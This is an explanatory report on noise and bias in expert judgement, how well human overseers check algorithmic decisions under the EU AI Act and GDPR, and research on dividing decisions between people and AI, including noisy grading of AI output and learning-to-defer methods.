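| | Shop | Warehouse | Restaurant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriter A | $1,000 | $1,400 | $1,800 | $1,400 |
| Underwriter B | $800 | $600 | $1,600 | $1,000 |
| Average of the two | $900 | $1,000 | $1,700 | $1,200 |

*Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article applying the book to radiation oncology, gives the formula:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

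System noise is the total of level noise and pattern noise. On the three policies, the underwriters' quotes differ from the policy's average by $100, $400 and $100, and the average of the squares is 60,000. Each underwriter's own average is $200 away from the overall average of $1,200, so level noise accounts for 200², or 40,000. The remaining 20,000 is pattern noise, mostly because A considers the warehouse much riskier than B does.

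These figures can't show whether A always worries about warehouses or had just read about a fire in one. The formula counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise, and separating the two requires giving A the same case again after A has forgotten it. The remedies differ. An insurer can tell B that B's prices are lower than A's, but A and B may need to agree on a rule for warehouses. If A's opinion changes from day to day, a rule about B won't help.

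There is good evidence that experts sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgements. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues, 2022) analysed diagnoses by 102 radiologists who read up to 109 mammograms twice, three to nine months apart. The typical radiologist changed the diagnosis in 21% of cases. Thirteen physicians who read 300 images of the lower spine twice changed their diagnosis in 13% of cases.

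Litvinova and colleagues start from a simple model in which experts are interchangeable and each samples cues from the case. If a proportion P of them would give the correct answer, the chance that one expert gives two different answers is:

I = 2P(1 − P)

With P at 80%, this is 32%. Two different experts would also disagree 32% of the time, because in this model a second expert is no different from the first on another day. If an organisation's staff disagree with each other much more than with their own earlier judgements, they probably have lasting differences of opinion, and training or a common rule might help.

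In the real data, radiologists changed their minds most often about the mammograms that divided their colleagues, whether or not the majority diagnosis was right. Agreement and consistency therefore showed that the evidence in a case pointed clearly to one diagnosis, which was sometimes wrong.

### Why noise alone doesn't justify a formula

Kahneman suggests that a company with noisy judgements ask whether a simple rule or algorithm could replace them. A fixed formula has no noise, but it can still have bias, which is the average error. Mean squared error is the sum of squared noise and squared bias, and a noise audit measures only the noise.

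Suppose the average of A's and B's quotes is exactly right for every policy. The mean squared error of their individual quotes is then 60,000. A formula that overcharges every customer by $200 has a mean squared error of 40,000, which is better, but if it overcharges by $300 the error is 90,000, which is worse. The insurer can't tell which formula it has without some evidence about the right premiums.

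Averaging independent judgements is a safer remedy, since it reduces noise without adding a new bias. The average of four independent quotes for the same policy has half the noise of a single quote. However, four quotes cost four times as much, and averaging doesn't remove any mistake that all four underwriters share.

### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

Consistency is easy to achieve by giving every case the same answer. *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) therefore proposed an index that also requires an expert to respond differently to different cases:

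CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

In the usual version, each expert judges every case at least twice. Discrimination is the variance of the expert's average ratings for the cases, multiplied by the number of times the expert rated each one. Inconsistency is the average variance of the repeated ratings. Suppose three admissions readers rate three applications twice on a scale from 1 to 10:

| | Application 1 | Application 2 | Application 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
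|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 8, 9 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Reader B | 4, 7 | 6, 3 | 5, 8 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.44 |
| Reader C | 8, 9 | 5, 6 | 2, 3 | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |

Reader A's average ratings are 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5. Their variance is 9, and doubling it gives 18. Each pair of A's ratings, such as 2 and 3, has a variance of 0.5, and dividing 18 by 0.5 gives an index of 36. Given many applications, a reader who rated at random would score about 1, and Reader B does no better than that.

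Reader C has the same score as A but ranks the applicants in the opposite order. At least one of them must be badly wrong, and the index can't show which. C might simply prefer short essays. Comparing the two readers would reveal the disagreement, but if every reader preferred short essays, they would all agree and all have excellent scores.

Evidence that the index identifies real experts is mixed. In two studies in the 2003 paper, it separated experts from non-experts. But Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios, and in their first study the three groups' scores did not differ significantly. The scores were not related to flight experience either. Without outcomes to check the ratings against, it is hard to tell whether the index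 missed the pilots' skill or whether flying hours don't teach people to judge weather risk from written scenarios.

A low score is more useful than a high one. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* cites Kahneman's point that noise shows there is error, but a lack of noise doesn't rule error out. An employer could reasonably stop relying on Reader B's ratings, but would need other evidence before relying on Reader A's.

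### Two scores for the same applicant

An algorithm's score can also be partly arbitrary. Two equally good models may score the same person differently because their developers trained them on different years of data. If a human decision-maker follows whichever score they see, the applicant's outcome depends on which years the developers chose.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this during the 2022 admissions cycle of a highly selective American university. They built two models that predicted admission from past decisions, because giving some applicants deliberately low scores would have been unethical. One model was trained on one year of applications and the other on two. They were about equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.82 on that cycle's early applicants.

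For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions officers saw. Scores ran from 1 to 10, and officers didn't know which model had produced them. The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants, or 73.2%, by an average of about two points. For those applicants, the admission rates were:

| | Lower score shown | Higher score shown |
|---|---|---|
| First model gave the higher score | 4.20% | 4.48% |
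| Second model gave the higher score | 3.71% | 4.27% |

Seeing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true effect could easily be zero. The effect did not appear to be larger among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, or to increase steadily as the gap between the two scores widened.

This is good evidence against a large effect. But the experiment, though big for this field, couldn't rule out an increase of about 1.1 percentage points, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an increase of that size would improve an applicant's chances by more than a quarter.

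The officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have used it while sensibly ignoring small differences. Lee and colleagues can't tell which. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, which they take as a sign that the scores mattered. But the models were built to predict admission, so the same pattern would appear even if the officers had never looked at a score.

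How the university used the score may also explain the result. In Kentucky, a recommendation to release defendants changed judges' decisions even though the scoring method stayed the same. The university gave its officers only a rough signal to help them decide where to spend their time, with no recommendation or cut-off. The officers also had letters of recommendation, which the models did not.

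The choice of model had little effect, which is reassuring for applicants but doesn't show that the officers chose well. Officers who tossed a coin for every applicant would have been just as unaffected by the score. The experiment recorded one decision per application, so it provides no evidence about whether a different officer would have made the same one. The university could find out by having a second group of officers independently read a sample of the applications.

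### Specialists who grade AI output

AI developers have a similar problem when they claim that a system matches human experts at work with no answer key, such as writing a legal memo. A common test is to show graders the system's work and a professional's without labels, and count how often each wins. If each wins half the time, the developer may report that the system is as good as the professional.

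Disagreement between graders makes such a tie more likely. Suppose the professional's work really is better in 80% of pairs, and two graders agree with each other 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and all pairs are equally hard, each grader picks the better work about 82% of the time, and the professional wins only 69% of the comparisons. If the graders were guessing, the result would be a tie however good the professional was, and adding more pairs would make the tie look more precise. A claim of parity should therefore be reported with the graders' agreement rate. Even high agreement doesn't show that the graders are right, since they may all prefer the more polished document and miss the same error in it.

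Human ratings can be very unreliable at the level of detail people want from them. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of language models that grade AI's performance on occupational tasks, checked the human ratings it used for comparison by splitting the raters for each of 237 occupations into two random halves and comparing the halves' average ratings. The median correlation over 200 splits was 0.049, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Correcting for the smaller size of each half raised this only to 0.093. For broad families of occupations, the corrected figure was 0.731.

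Those ratings might support a claim that AI does better in one broad family of jobs than in another, but not a ranking of individual occupations. On standard assumptions, even a perfect grader would correlate at only about 0.30 with the human averages for occupations, so a language model that matched them poorly could still be a good grader. The low figure partly reflects differences between the tasks sampled within an occupation, so it doesn't measure how often two people disagree about the same piece of work. Measuring that would take a noise audit, in which several people independently judge the same work.

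Noise in human answers also affects simpler tests. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* examined two benchmarks that use people's labels as the correct answers, and found that noise in those labels could change the measured performance of both humans and ChatGPT, often by a statistically significant amount.

Using a language model as the grader doesn't solve this. A fixed formula is free of noise, as Sibony and Sunstein say algorithms are, but language models as people usually run them are not. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026) had the same model, Opus, grade identical slide decks for bankers twice. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of grades are identical, was 0.77 in one round and 0.78 in another. There were only 34 pairs of grades in total, so the true values could be much lower. The grade for an unchanged deck could differ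 by about 8 points from one grading to the next.

The model's grading also seemed to vary between sessions, because scores for decks graded in the same session tended to rise or fall together. A developer who grades the old version of a system in one session and the new version in another could mistake that shift for an improvement. Mixing both versions in every session and grading each deck several times would help.

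### Relying on a model's advice without ground truth

A language model's variability can also be useful, because a user can ask the same question many times without the model remembering its earlier answers. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, a proposal from September, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) use this to judge how far to rely on a recommendation. They define a recommendation's "epistemic warrant" as the range of situations in which it holds, and estimate it with four groups of tests.

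Suppose a model recommends a laptop over a tablet for college students:

| Test | Example | Result if the model changes its preference |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Ask it ten more times | No warrant |
| Reword it without changing the decision | Swap the options, or ask which is worse | No warrant |
| Make it narrower | Ask about engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| Broaden or shift it | Ask about high-school students | Basic warrant |

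The first test a recommendation fails determines its category, and a recommendation that passes every test is well supported. If it fails at the third stage, the user knows to find out what kind of student the computer is meant for.

These tests can expose problems even when a model reports high confidence. When Vardi and Sedoc asked whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets at a 100-seat venue or 750 at a 1,000-seat one, two models reported 100% confidence in their answers. Both models' answers changed when the question was repeated and when it was reworded. Across 100 everyday and professional questions, the share of recommendations with no warrant ranged from 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 81% for a small Llama model.

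Since nobody can observe warrant directly, Vardi and Sedoc looked for indirect evidence that the categories are valid. They expected people to agree more about questions where the model's recommendation had stronger warrant. Agreement rose with warrant for six of the seven models, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.59. They also tested six models on 40 questions that experts had written or reviewed to fit particular categories. The models' results matched the intended category 30% to 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

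That is enough to take the idea seriously, but not to rely on the category for a single important decision, because the tests are noisy. A model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance of giving it ten times in a row, so the same recommendation could be classed as having no warrant one day and strong warrant the next.

Agreement among people is also a weak check on whether advice is right. People split almost evenly when asked whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, while two Claude models gave recommendations with strong warrant. The models may have had better information than the public, or they may have been consistently wrong. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could have strong warrant for everything it recommends, which is the same problem as Reader C's.

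As with the index, a failure is more informative than a pass. If a model's preference changes when someone swaps the order of the options, the user has little reason to follow it, though the options may just be equally good. If the preference never changes, the user still needs some reason to think the model knows the subject. The user could use Cooke's method and test the model on closely related questions with known answers. For example, an insurer could ask a model to predict total claims for groups of old policies the model hasn't seen, and compare its predictions with the underwriters'.

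## European law: the duty to appoint competent human overseers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, law enforcement and credit assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions that a computer makes alone since 2018. Both laws rely on a person to protect others from a machine's mistakes, but neither sets a standard for how well that person must do it.

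### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers, which develop a system, and deployers, which use it. Article 14 is mostly about how providers design the system. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect malfunctions
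- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

A provider has to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but doesn't have to show that they resist it. Awareness seems to be weak protection, since many of the physicians in Pakistan accepted planted errors despite their training. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The deployer controls much of the context, including how many cases a reviewer handles in a day and how managers react to an override.

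According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system following the provider's instructions, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for police and border control. The Act does not expressly require keeping the first person's conclusion from the second, though this is the most important safeguard when fingerprint examiners verify each other's work.

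### Which duties apply now

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and the Council therefore postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR limits on automated decisions | May 2018 |
| Supporting staff's knowledge of AI (AI Act, Article 4) | February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
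| Articles 14 and 26, for uses such as hiring and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review confirms that credit assessment is among the uses with the December 2027 date.

The same regulation weakened the one staff-related duty in the AI Act that already applies. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but they explicitly do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

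If a private lender starts using a system before December 2027, the high-risk rules will cover it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

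Organisations could seemingly avoid this rule by having an employee approve each decision, because the decision would then not be "solely" automated. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited this option in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to meet their payments. After a lender refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ, OQ complained about SCHUFA to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse and then went to court. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision.

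The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation of the score, because the lender couldn't give one and the agency wouldn't have to.

The judgment doesn't define how much reliance is too much, and how often staff agree with a score is a poor measure of it. Suppose a model makes the correct recommendation for 900 of 1,000 applicants and reviewers override it 50 times. The reviewers agree with the model 95% of the time whether or not their overrides are right, but the number of correct decisions ranges from 850, if every override reverses a correct recommendation, to 950, if every override corrects a mistake.

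This judgment is also in some tension with the evidence on accuracy, because most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have predicted better by following the algorithm more closely. Article 22 allows an organisation to follow a score closely, but only if one of the exceptions applies and the organisation provides the safeguards that go with it.

Article 22 may change. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes an April compromise text that keeps the prohibition but makes the contract exception easier to use. Under that text, a lender could rely on the exception even if a person could have made the decision. Member states agreed a negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). None of this is law yet, because talks with the European Parliament start only once Parliament has its own position,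 as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports.

### What regulators consider meaningful

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, defines meaningful and effective human oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Oversight is meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Many of the reviewers in earlier sections would not meet these definitions. But the EDPS says the paper is not a legal interpretation, so an organisation that falls short has not necessarily broken the law.

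The Dutch data protection authority took a similar view when it consulted on guidance in 2025. It said that human intervention must be more than symbolic, and that a shortage of time or an unclear interface can undermine it.

The EDPS adopts four conditions from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. Overseers need the power to intervene, access to relevant information, the freedom to use their power, and intentions that fit the role. Two of its examples show why the last two conditions matter. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated demands that welfare recipients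 repay money. Many sent the demands out without proper review because management had set volume targets.

An overseer can also be skilled and free to act but still put the wrong interests first. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

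The EDPS also recommends some tests. Airport security software, for example, routinely uses the planted-error method by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage and immediately telling screeners whether they caught them. For training, the EDPS recommends showing overseers cases where the system failed. It also wants outside auditors to check how much staff depend on the system.

### No error rate, test or interval

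Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 defines "competence", sets a maximum error rate or requires anyone to test an overseer. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system but not the people overseeing it, so a deployer could comply fully with that duty and never learn how many of the system's mistakes its staff catch.

The duty to keep records doesn't fill the gap, because the system's automatic logs need not include what the reviewer thought before seeing its output. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short for credit, because many borrowers who eventually default are still making payments at that point. Banks and other regulated financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with financial-services law on internal governance, and keep the logs under that law too.

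There is good reason not to write a single error rate into the Act, because the same articles cover exam marking, border control and medical devices, and how well a reviewer must perform to improve on a machine depends on the machine's accuracy. But lawmakers could have required deployers to measure their overseers' performance and report the results without setting a pass mark. The EDPS calls for standard metrics of human oversight and warns that oversight could become a formality without them. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying both articles, which may still include some of these measures.

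Organisations may do very little to meet this duty. According to a practitioner's account published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies document it by pointing to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

### What a lender could show

Suppose a fictional company, Harbour Loans, uses a model that estimates the risk of default and recommends approving or refusing each application. Twelve reviewers make the final decisions. The company could collect much better evidence than most organisations have:

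| Article 26 requires | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Job titles and years of experience | Risk estimates that reviewers record before seeing the model's, compared with later repayments; results on test files with planted errors |
| Training | Certificates of attendance | Test results of trained reviewers against those of colleagues randomly chosen to train later |
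| Authority | A line in the job description | Records of overrides that took effect without penalty or a manager's permission |
| Support | An organisational chart | Time spent per file, access to original documents, and accuracy on busy and quiet days |

Repayment records cover only the applicants who got loans. To judge refusals, Harbour Loans could assign files to reviewers at random and use the results of the more lenient reviewers, as the bail researchers did with judges.

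Reviewers who catch most planted errors can still make decisions worse overall if they also overturn sound recommendations. Suppose that in 2% of 10,000 applications, the data contain a mistake such as somebody else's debt, and each mistake leads to a wrong recommendation. In the test, reviewers catch 75% of such mistakes and overturn 2% of sound recommendations. At those rates they would correct 150 of the 200 wrong recommendations and spoil 196 of the 9,800 right ones, so there would be more wrong decisions than without them. If they overturned only 1% of sound recommendations, they would spoil 98, and there would be fewer wrong decisions than without them. The company would need about 1,000 sound test files to have an 80% chance of telling a 2% rate from a 1% rate, so it would have to pool the reviewers' results.

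Under Article 14, oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A reviewer could do well on all these tests without reducing those risks, because predicting defaults well mainly protects the lender from losses. Harbour Loans should therefore also test whether reviewers notice unfair treatment. It could create pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or apparent ethnic origin, and attach a worse recommendation to one of the two. The applications in each pair would have to go to different reviewers, or the purpose of the test would be obvious.

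The company would also have to choose how often to repeat the tests. Repeating them every six months and after each change to the model would be reasonable, but the Act requires neither.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that the problem is more fundamental than missing metrics. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Others stress that staff must be free to override the algorithm, or require "meaningful" review, as Washington State does for some government uses of facial recognition.

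Green finds that the policies assume people can oversee algorithms, while the vast majority of research suggests that they can't do it reliably. Green also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of a tool by pointing to the human who has the final say. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, who may be a junior employee with little control over the system.

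The claim about ability is somewhat too strong, since the hotline staff in Allegheny County caught many of their tool's errors. But they had independent information that many overseers lack, which supports Green's narrower complaint that lawmakers shouldn't simply assume overseers have this ability.

The claim about legitimacy is harder to test because it depends on what agencies would have done if they could not have used human oversight as a justification. Some would have dropped a controversial tool, but others might have used it with no human check. Blame-shifting is better documented. The EDPS cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls such operators "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for a crash and protect the technology's reputation.

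Green doesn't want to abolish human oversight or ban algorithms from government. The proposal has two stages:

1. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency must justify it in writing. If the tool violates fundamental rights, doesn't suit the decision or is untrustworthy, the agency shouldn't use it even with oversight. Otherwise, it has to present evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the planned oversight works.
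2. The agency publishes the justification and can't use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review it and the report has received approval.

This would reverse the usual order, in which an organisation appoints an overseer and learns later, if ever, whether the oversight works. The main difficulty is getting evidence beforehand. Tests on old cases can't show how staff will behave after a year with a tool that is nearly always right. An agency could start with a trial in which the tool influences no decisions, as tennis authorities do with line-calling systems, then approve the tool for a limited period and test the staff again.

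The proposal also requires justification for the algorithm but not for the existing human decisions. If those decisions are as poor as some of the bail judges', a long approval process also harms people by prolonging them. A fairer rule would require the agency to publish the same evidence about its current practice.

### Reasons for a human that don't depend on accuracy

A human reviewer might be worth having even if they don't make decisions more accurate. Green describes a widely held principle that governments should respond to people's individual circumstances, and cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. Algorithms can also threaten due process, because the people affected may get no notice of a decision and no real chance to inspect or challenge it. The best case for human review is based on accountability, a hearing and the ability to contest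 a decision, which depend on the reviewer's skill to different degrees.

Accountability requires someone who must explain a decision and has the power to correct it. A senior manager can do this without being good at predicting defaults. But blaming a reviewer for missing an error is fair only if there is evidence that a competent person with the same time and information would have caught it. Without that evidence, the organisation should answer for the error.

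A hearing has some value regardless of the listener's skill, because many people want to explain themselves to someone who can understand them. It has much less value if nothing they say can change the result. If Harbour Loans tells applicants that a hearing improves decisions, it needs evidence that its reviewers respond to relevant facts, such as a new job, and ignore irrelevant ones, such as how confidently someone speaks. It could test this by changing one fact at a time in written cases.

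Reviewing a contested decision requires less skill than unprompted oversight, because the applicant has already done the hardest part, which is finding the error. A reviewer who searches 10,000 files for debts that belong to someone else will probably miss some, but an applicant who sees such a debt listed knows at once that it's wrong. The reviewer then only has to check a document. This works only if the lender shows applicants the data and reasons behind its decision, and it doesn't help those who never appeal. It also works less well when the dispute is about how the model weighs correct facts, since the reviewer then needs good judgement about risk.

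Harbour Loans could therefore offer a useful appeal even if its reviewers were worse than the model at predicting defaults. A reviewer would hear the applicant, correct any wrong data and run the model again. The reviewer would still need the authority to reverse the new result, because an applicant entitled to human intervention under Article 22 needs more than a second automated answer. The quality of those reversals would depend on the reviewer's judgement, so the company would have to test that judgement.

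## Turning test results into rules about who decides

Once Harbour Loans has tested its model and its reviewers, it has to decide who gets the final say on each application. It has five main options, and each needs different evidence:

| Rule | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The machine decides every case | Lower losses than the expert on a representative sample |
| The expert decides every case | Lower losses than the machine on the same sample, after counting the cost of the expert's time |
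| Divide the cases between them | Losses of each on every type of case, measured on new cases |
| Combine their predictions with a formula | Predictions the expert recorded before seeing the machine's, with outcomes |
| Let only some experts override | Each expert's record when disagreeing with the machine |

Overall results can show only whether the machine or the expert should make every decision. The other three rules can do better, but they depend on who is right when the two disagree, and measuring that takes far more data.

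### Dividing cases by expected loss

A company that divides its cases should send a case to the expert when:

L_M(x) > L_E(x) + c

L_M(x) is the expected loss if the machine decides a case with features x, L_E(x) is the expected loss if the expert decides it, and c is the cost of the expert's time. Each expected loss is the sum, over all kinds of mistake, of the chance of the mistake times the loss it causes.

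Suppose Harbour Loans loses €5,000 when it lends to someone who defaults, and €1,000 in profit when it refuses someone who would have repaid. If the model's estimates are well calibrated, it should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 1 in 6. Suppose also that reviewers refuse 60% of the applicants who would default and 10% of those who would repay, whatever the model's estimate, and that a review costs €60:

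| Model's estimate of default | Model's decision | Model's expected loss | Reviewer's expected loss | Reviewer's loss plus time | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Approve | €250 | €195 | €255 | Model |
| 15% | Approve | €750 | €385 | €445 | Reviewer |
| 30% | Refuse | €700 | €670 | €730 | Model |
| 60% | Refuse | €400 | €1,240 | €1,300 | Model |

When the estimated chance of default is 5%, the reviewer's mistakes cost less than the model's, but the saving doesn't cover the cost of the review. At 15%, the reviewer is right 85.5% of the time and the model 85%, but the reviewer's expected loss is about half as large because the reviewer catches many of the defaults. At 30%, the reviewer is right 81% of the time and the model 30%, but using the model costs less. It refuses everyone at that level, so its only mistakes are refusing people who would have repaid, and those cost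 less than defaults. With these figures, reviewers should get the applications with estimates between about 5% and 29%.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this kind of division. Online participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each one was. In a first stage with 1,501 participants, people did better than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, and worse when it was more confident. The researchers then tried several rules on new participants:

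| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| Participants, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise participants without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise participants with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between the participants and the AI worked better than giving them all to either one, although the gain over the AI alone was only 1.6 percentage points. A formula that combined both estimates for every statement would have reached 75.3%, which is hardly better. However, the participants were members of the public. An expert with private information might be able to correct the AI in some cases where it is confident but wrong, and if the cases were divided this way, the expert would never see them.

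### Learning to defer

Learning-to-defer methods use all of a case's features to choose between the machine and the expert. The training data for each case consist of the features, the correct answer and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the model one output for each possible answer and an extra one for "defer". The outputs are shares that add up to 1, and training minimises this loss:

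−log(s_y) − 1[m = y] × log(s_d)

Here, s_y is the share on the correct answer, s_d is the share on deferring, and m is the expert's answer. The bracketed term is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise, so training always raises the share on the correct answer but raises the share on deferring only in cases the expert got right.

Suppose the machine's best answer is right 70% of the time in a certain type of case, and the expert is right 80%. The share for the best answer then settles at 0.7/1.8, or 39%, and the share for deferring at 0.8/1.8, or 44%, so the system defers. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, comparing the shares leads to the same choices as comparing the true chances of being right. The method can also include the cost of the expert's time, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) allows a different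 fee for each of several experts.

A simpler approach is to train the machine first, estimate the expert's accuracy separately, and then compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail when the machine is a simple model. In their example, the expert handles the larger of two groups perfectly. A machine trained on everyone has to fit both groups and does badly on each. If the machine and the deferral rule are trained together, the rule can send the larger group to the expert, and the machine can fit just the smaller one.

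Either way, the company has to pay experts to answer cases of every type, including those it will later give to the machine. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) treats deciding which expert answers are worth buying as a separate problem.

### When experts or cases change

Most of these methods assume that an expert's accuracy stays the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. A rule based on their average specificity would send them too few cases in the early morning and too many later.

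Mou and colleagues measured how much this mistake lowers accuracy, using simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of real people labelling images. For a person whose accuracy fell sharply towards the end of a session, an ordinary deferral system got 90.4% of images right, while one that accounted for the decline got 93.7%. For a steadier person, the gain was only 0.9 percentage points. When the researchers used each person's 200 real answers instead, the gains were similar, but the smallest could have been due to chance.

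Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of a session. An unexpected change is harder to handle, because the system can check the expert's accuracy only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired expert, it can't detect when the expert has recovered. The method in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) partly addresses this by updating its estimates for all the experts each time it consults one.

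Cases can change too. When the breast-screening system's scores shifted upwards in London, any rule that sent high scores to human readers would have sent them far more women than planned. A machine may also give wrong answers with high confidence scores on a new type of case, and then the expert never sees those cases. The simplest protection is to give a small random sample of cases to both the machine and the expert, regardless of the rule. This would reveal both kinds of change, although the expert's time makes it expensive.

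### Do combinations beat the better of the two?

Usually the arrangement is simpler than any of these methods, and the machine gives advice while a person makes the final decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

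People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% alone and 90% with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This is plausible, but they compared different experiments and didn't test the explanation directly.

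In October, the same researchers published a much larger synthesis, limited to generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. As in the earlier analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so the agents may have misread some studies. But a serious error is less likely because the results agree with those of the earlier analysis, which covered almost entirely different experiments.

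Only 171 of the 1,955 results included how well the AI performed on its own. Most of this research therefore can't show whether a person should have been involved, and a company that tests only whether AI helps its staff won't be able to tell either.

Neither synthesis is strong evidence against dividing cases. In more than 95% of the systems the earlier one covered, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. In the newer synthesis, combinations with some division of labour did significantly better than those without, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

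### Override rights that depend on skill

A few of the bail judges beat the algorithm but most did worse, so a single rule for all judges would either keep the best ones from using their skill or let the others keep making mistakes. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy is right for everyone. They also cite a hiring study in which managers who often overrode a test's recommendations hired worse employees.

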